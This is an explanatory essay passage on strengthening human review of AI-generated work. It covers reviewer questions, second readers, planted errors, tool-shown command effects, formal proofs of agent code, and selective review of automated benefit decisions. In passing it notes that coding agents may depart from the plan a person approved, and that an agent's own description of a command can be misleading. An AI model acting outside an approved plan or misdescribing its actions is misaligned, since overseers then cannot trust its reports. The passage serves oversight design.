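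People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than people who answered "what if" questions about changed steps. But the difference between them and people who had no extra questions was too small to rule out chance. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted faulty work most often. A company that asked its reviewers which questions to use would probably choose the less effective ones.

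The participants also saw the plan before they answered any questions, so this was not a test of judging first. A code reviewer can hardly write their own version of every pull request, but could spend two minutes listing what the change ought to do. For the checkout fix, the list might include "a customer whose bank replies late pays only once", which gives the reviewer a specific case to check. This is easy to try, though nobody seems to have tested it on agents' code.

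People may refuse to accept stricter versions of these measures. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues disliked the measures. It also quotes a warning that people typically abandon consumer products that require extra thought, while professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to tolerate them.

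### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of bad changes and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second catches only a quarter of what the first missed, the total is 70%. Each may also read less carefully because a colleague will look too. If that lowers their individual catch rates to 40%, the pair catches 64% at best, little more than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

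Laboratory studies disagree about whether a second searcher helps with rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in the second study, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Some faults are hard for everyone, and people and software also seem to miss the same ones, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed.

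Chen and Howe directly compared adding a second reader with planting targets. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The researchers imitated this with young adults searching artificial images, 4% of which contained a target. In the alternative, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

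In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, people with planted targets found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in sensitivity and dropped their plan to recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Planting targets may therefore be an alternative to using a second reader, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that it is better.

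When two radiologists read the same scan and a third settles their disagreements, the third never sees a cancer that both readers missed. A software team can reduce the number of problems that both reviewers miss by giving them different jobs, such as asking one to check the payment rules and the other to check what happens when the network fails. The team should also hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have finished.

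### Evidence that is easier to check

Explanations from an AI system often fail to stop reviewers from relying on its wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced this reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A useful test of any information that a tool shows a reviewer is whether it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task alone.

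Human review seems more meaningful for plans than for permission prompts, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A tool could help by listing every file the agent changed outside the approved plan.

Tools can also show reviewers the effects of a command. A prompt that contains only a line of code could add, "This deletes three branches. One contains work that exists nowhere else." The tool should determine these effects by trying the command on a copy of the project, because the agent's own description may contain the same mistake as its command. However, a trial on a copy cannot show what an outside payment service will do.

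Telling reviewers who or what wrote the code has less reliable effects. In an experiment with 28 students by Rahman and colleagues, those who knew that an AI model had written the code checked it more and did better at some repairs. In the larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, such labels made no detectable difference. A named owner may be more useful, but only if that person understands the change, so a project could require owners to describe in their own words what they tested.

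### Approving a specification instead of code

A mathematical proof can let the reviewer concentrate on the specification, which states exactly what the code must do and may be much shorter than the code. A program called a proof checker confirms that the code meets the specification in every case covered.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. The operating system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

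One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they run as a single sequence of steps and their inputs are no larger than a certain size. Someone who relies on this proof still has to judge whether their own program meets these conditions and whether it gives the right answers.

The specification can also be wrong. In the class-times task from *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. If the specification also treats such classes as overlapping, the checker will accept a proof that this code is correct. The reviewer then has to notice the mistake in the specification, which may be no easier than noticing it in the code. An assertion is in effect a one-line specification, and the programmers tested by Kaufman and Murali missed about half of the wrong ones.

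Reviewers can test a specification with examples, as they would test code. They should also ask what it leaves out. For example, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification "The function returns a sorted list." A complete specification would add that the result contains exactly the original items.

Proofs also need a programming language with a mathematically defined meaning, along with tools for writing and checking them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that older languages such as COBOL, which many organisations still use, may have neither. A bigger limit is that nobody knows how to specify some of the most important properties. A proof can establish that a lender's software applies its formula correctly, but people still have to judge whether the formula is fair to applicants.

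### Making refusal possible

None of these measures helps a reviewer who sees the fault but is not in a position to reject the change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and not assigning oversight to people who benefit from approval. GitHub already partly follows the second recommendation, because the developer who assigned Copilot the task cannot give a required approval.

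A target for cases closed can unintentionally discourage refusals. A reviewer who must close 20 cases an hour has three minutes for each. If a refusal takes 15 minutes to write up, it uses the time allotted for five approvals. The employer could count that time separately, or ask for equally detailed reasons for a sample of approvals. It could also promise not to discipline reviewers for refusing in good faith, even if the proposal turns out to be sound.

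The evidence for these protections is thin. The reports about NaviHealth suggest why reviewers need them, but do not show how many more errors reviewers would catch if the pressure stopped. Rewarding refusals would be a mistake, because a reviewer could earn more by rejecting good proposals. Employers could reward reviewers more fairly by testing them on a mix of planted errors and proposals known to be sound than by counting rejections.

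### Reviewing the riskiest decisions or all of them

Sending reviewers only the riskiest decisions could catch more errors, but it conflicts with the ICO's draft guidance, under which a decision that nobody checked remains solely automated even if the organisation checks others. For example, an agency might make 1,000 benefit decisions a month, 20 of them wrong. Reviewers who read all of them and catch 40% of the errors would find eight. If a filter instead sent them 200 decisions that included 16 of the wrong ones, and they caught 70% of those, they would find about 11.

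The case for selective review is that three more people get the right decision each month, with a fifth of the reading. It can also be a more honest approach. An agency that has somebody glance at all 1,000 decisions may describe every one as human and withhold the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. If it admits that 800 are automated, UK law entitles the people affected to those safeguards.

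The case for reviewing every decision starts with the four people whose wrong decisions the filter missed. Under full review, each had a 40% chance of a correction before losing any money. With the filter, they have no chance unless they complain, and many people don't. The filter's misses are also unlikely to be random. If it uses the same records as the software that made the decision, it will tend to miss people whose circumstances are not in those records, such as someone who missed an appointment because they were in hospital.

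The agency could check a random sample of the other 800 to see what the filter misses. But a sample of 100 would contain none of the four wrong decisions in nearly six months out of ten, so the agency would have to combine results over a long time. If the filter is itself an AI system, the agency may also still lack good methods for verifying the filter's work, since the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to verify oversight delegated to AI systems among its research priorities.

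The ICO's position allows an organisation to review only some decisions, but not to count the unchecked ones as human decisions. That seems right, because no human made them. The conflict is harder to avoid where the law restricts automating the unchecked decisions, as it does in the EU and, for decisions that rely on sensitive data, in the UK. There the agency may have to review every case, with enough staff to review the last ones properly.

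The harm a wrong decision does before anyone can correct it should also count. A late correction may be tolerable for a small payment that the agency can refund, but not for detention. Most software changes fall outside these rules, and no individual is entitled to have a person read a particular pull request. A team can therefore choose whichever arrangement prevents the most harm, provided it keeps checking some of the changes that its filter marks as safe.
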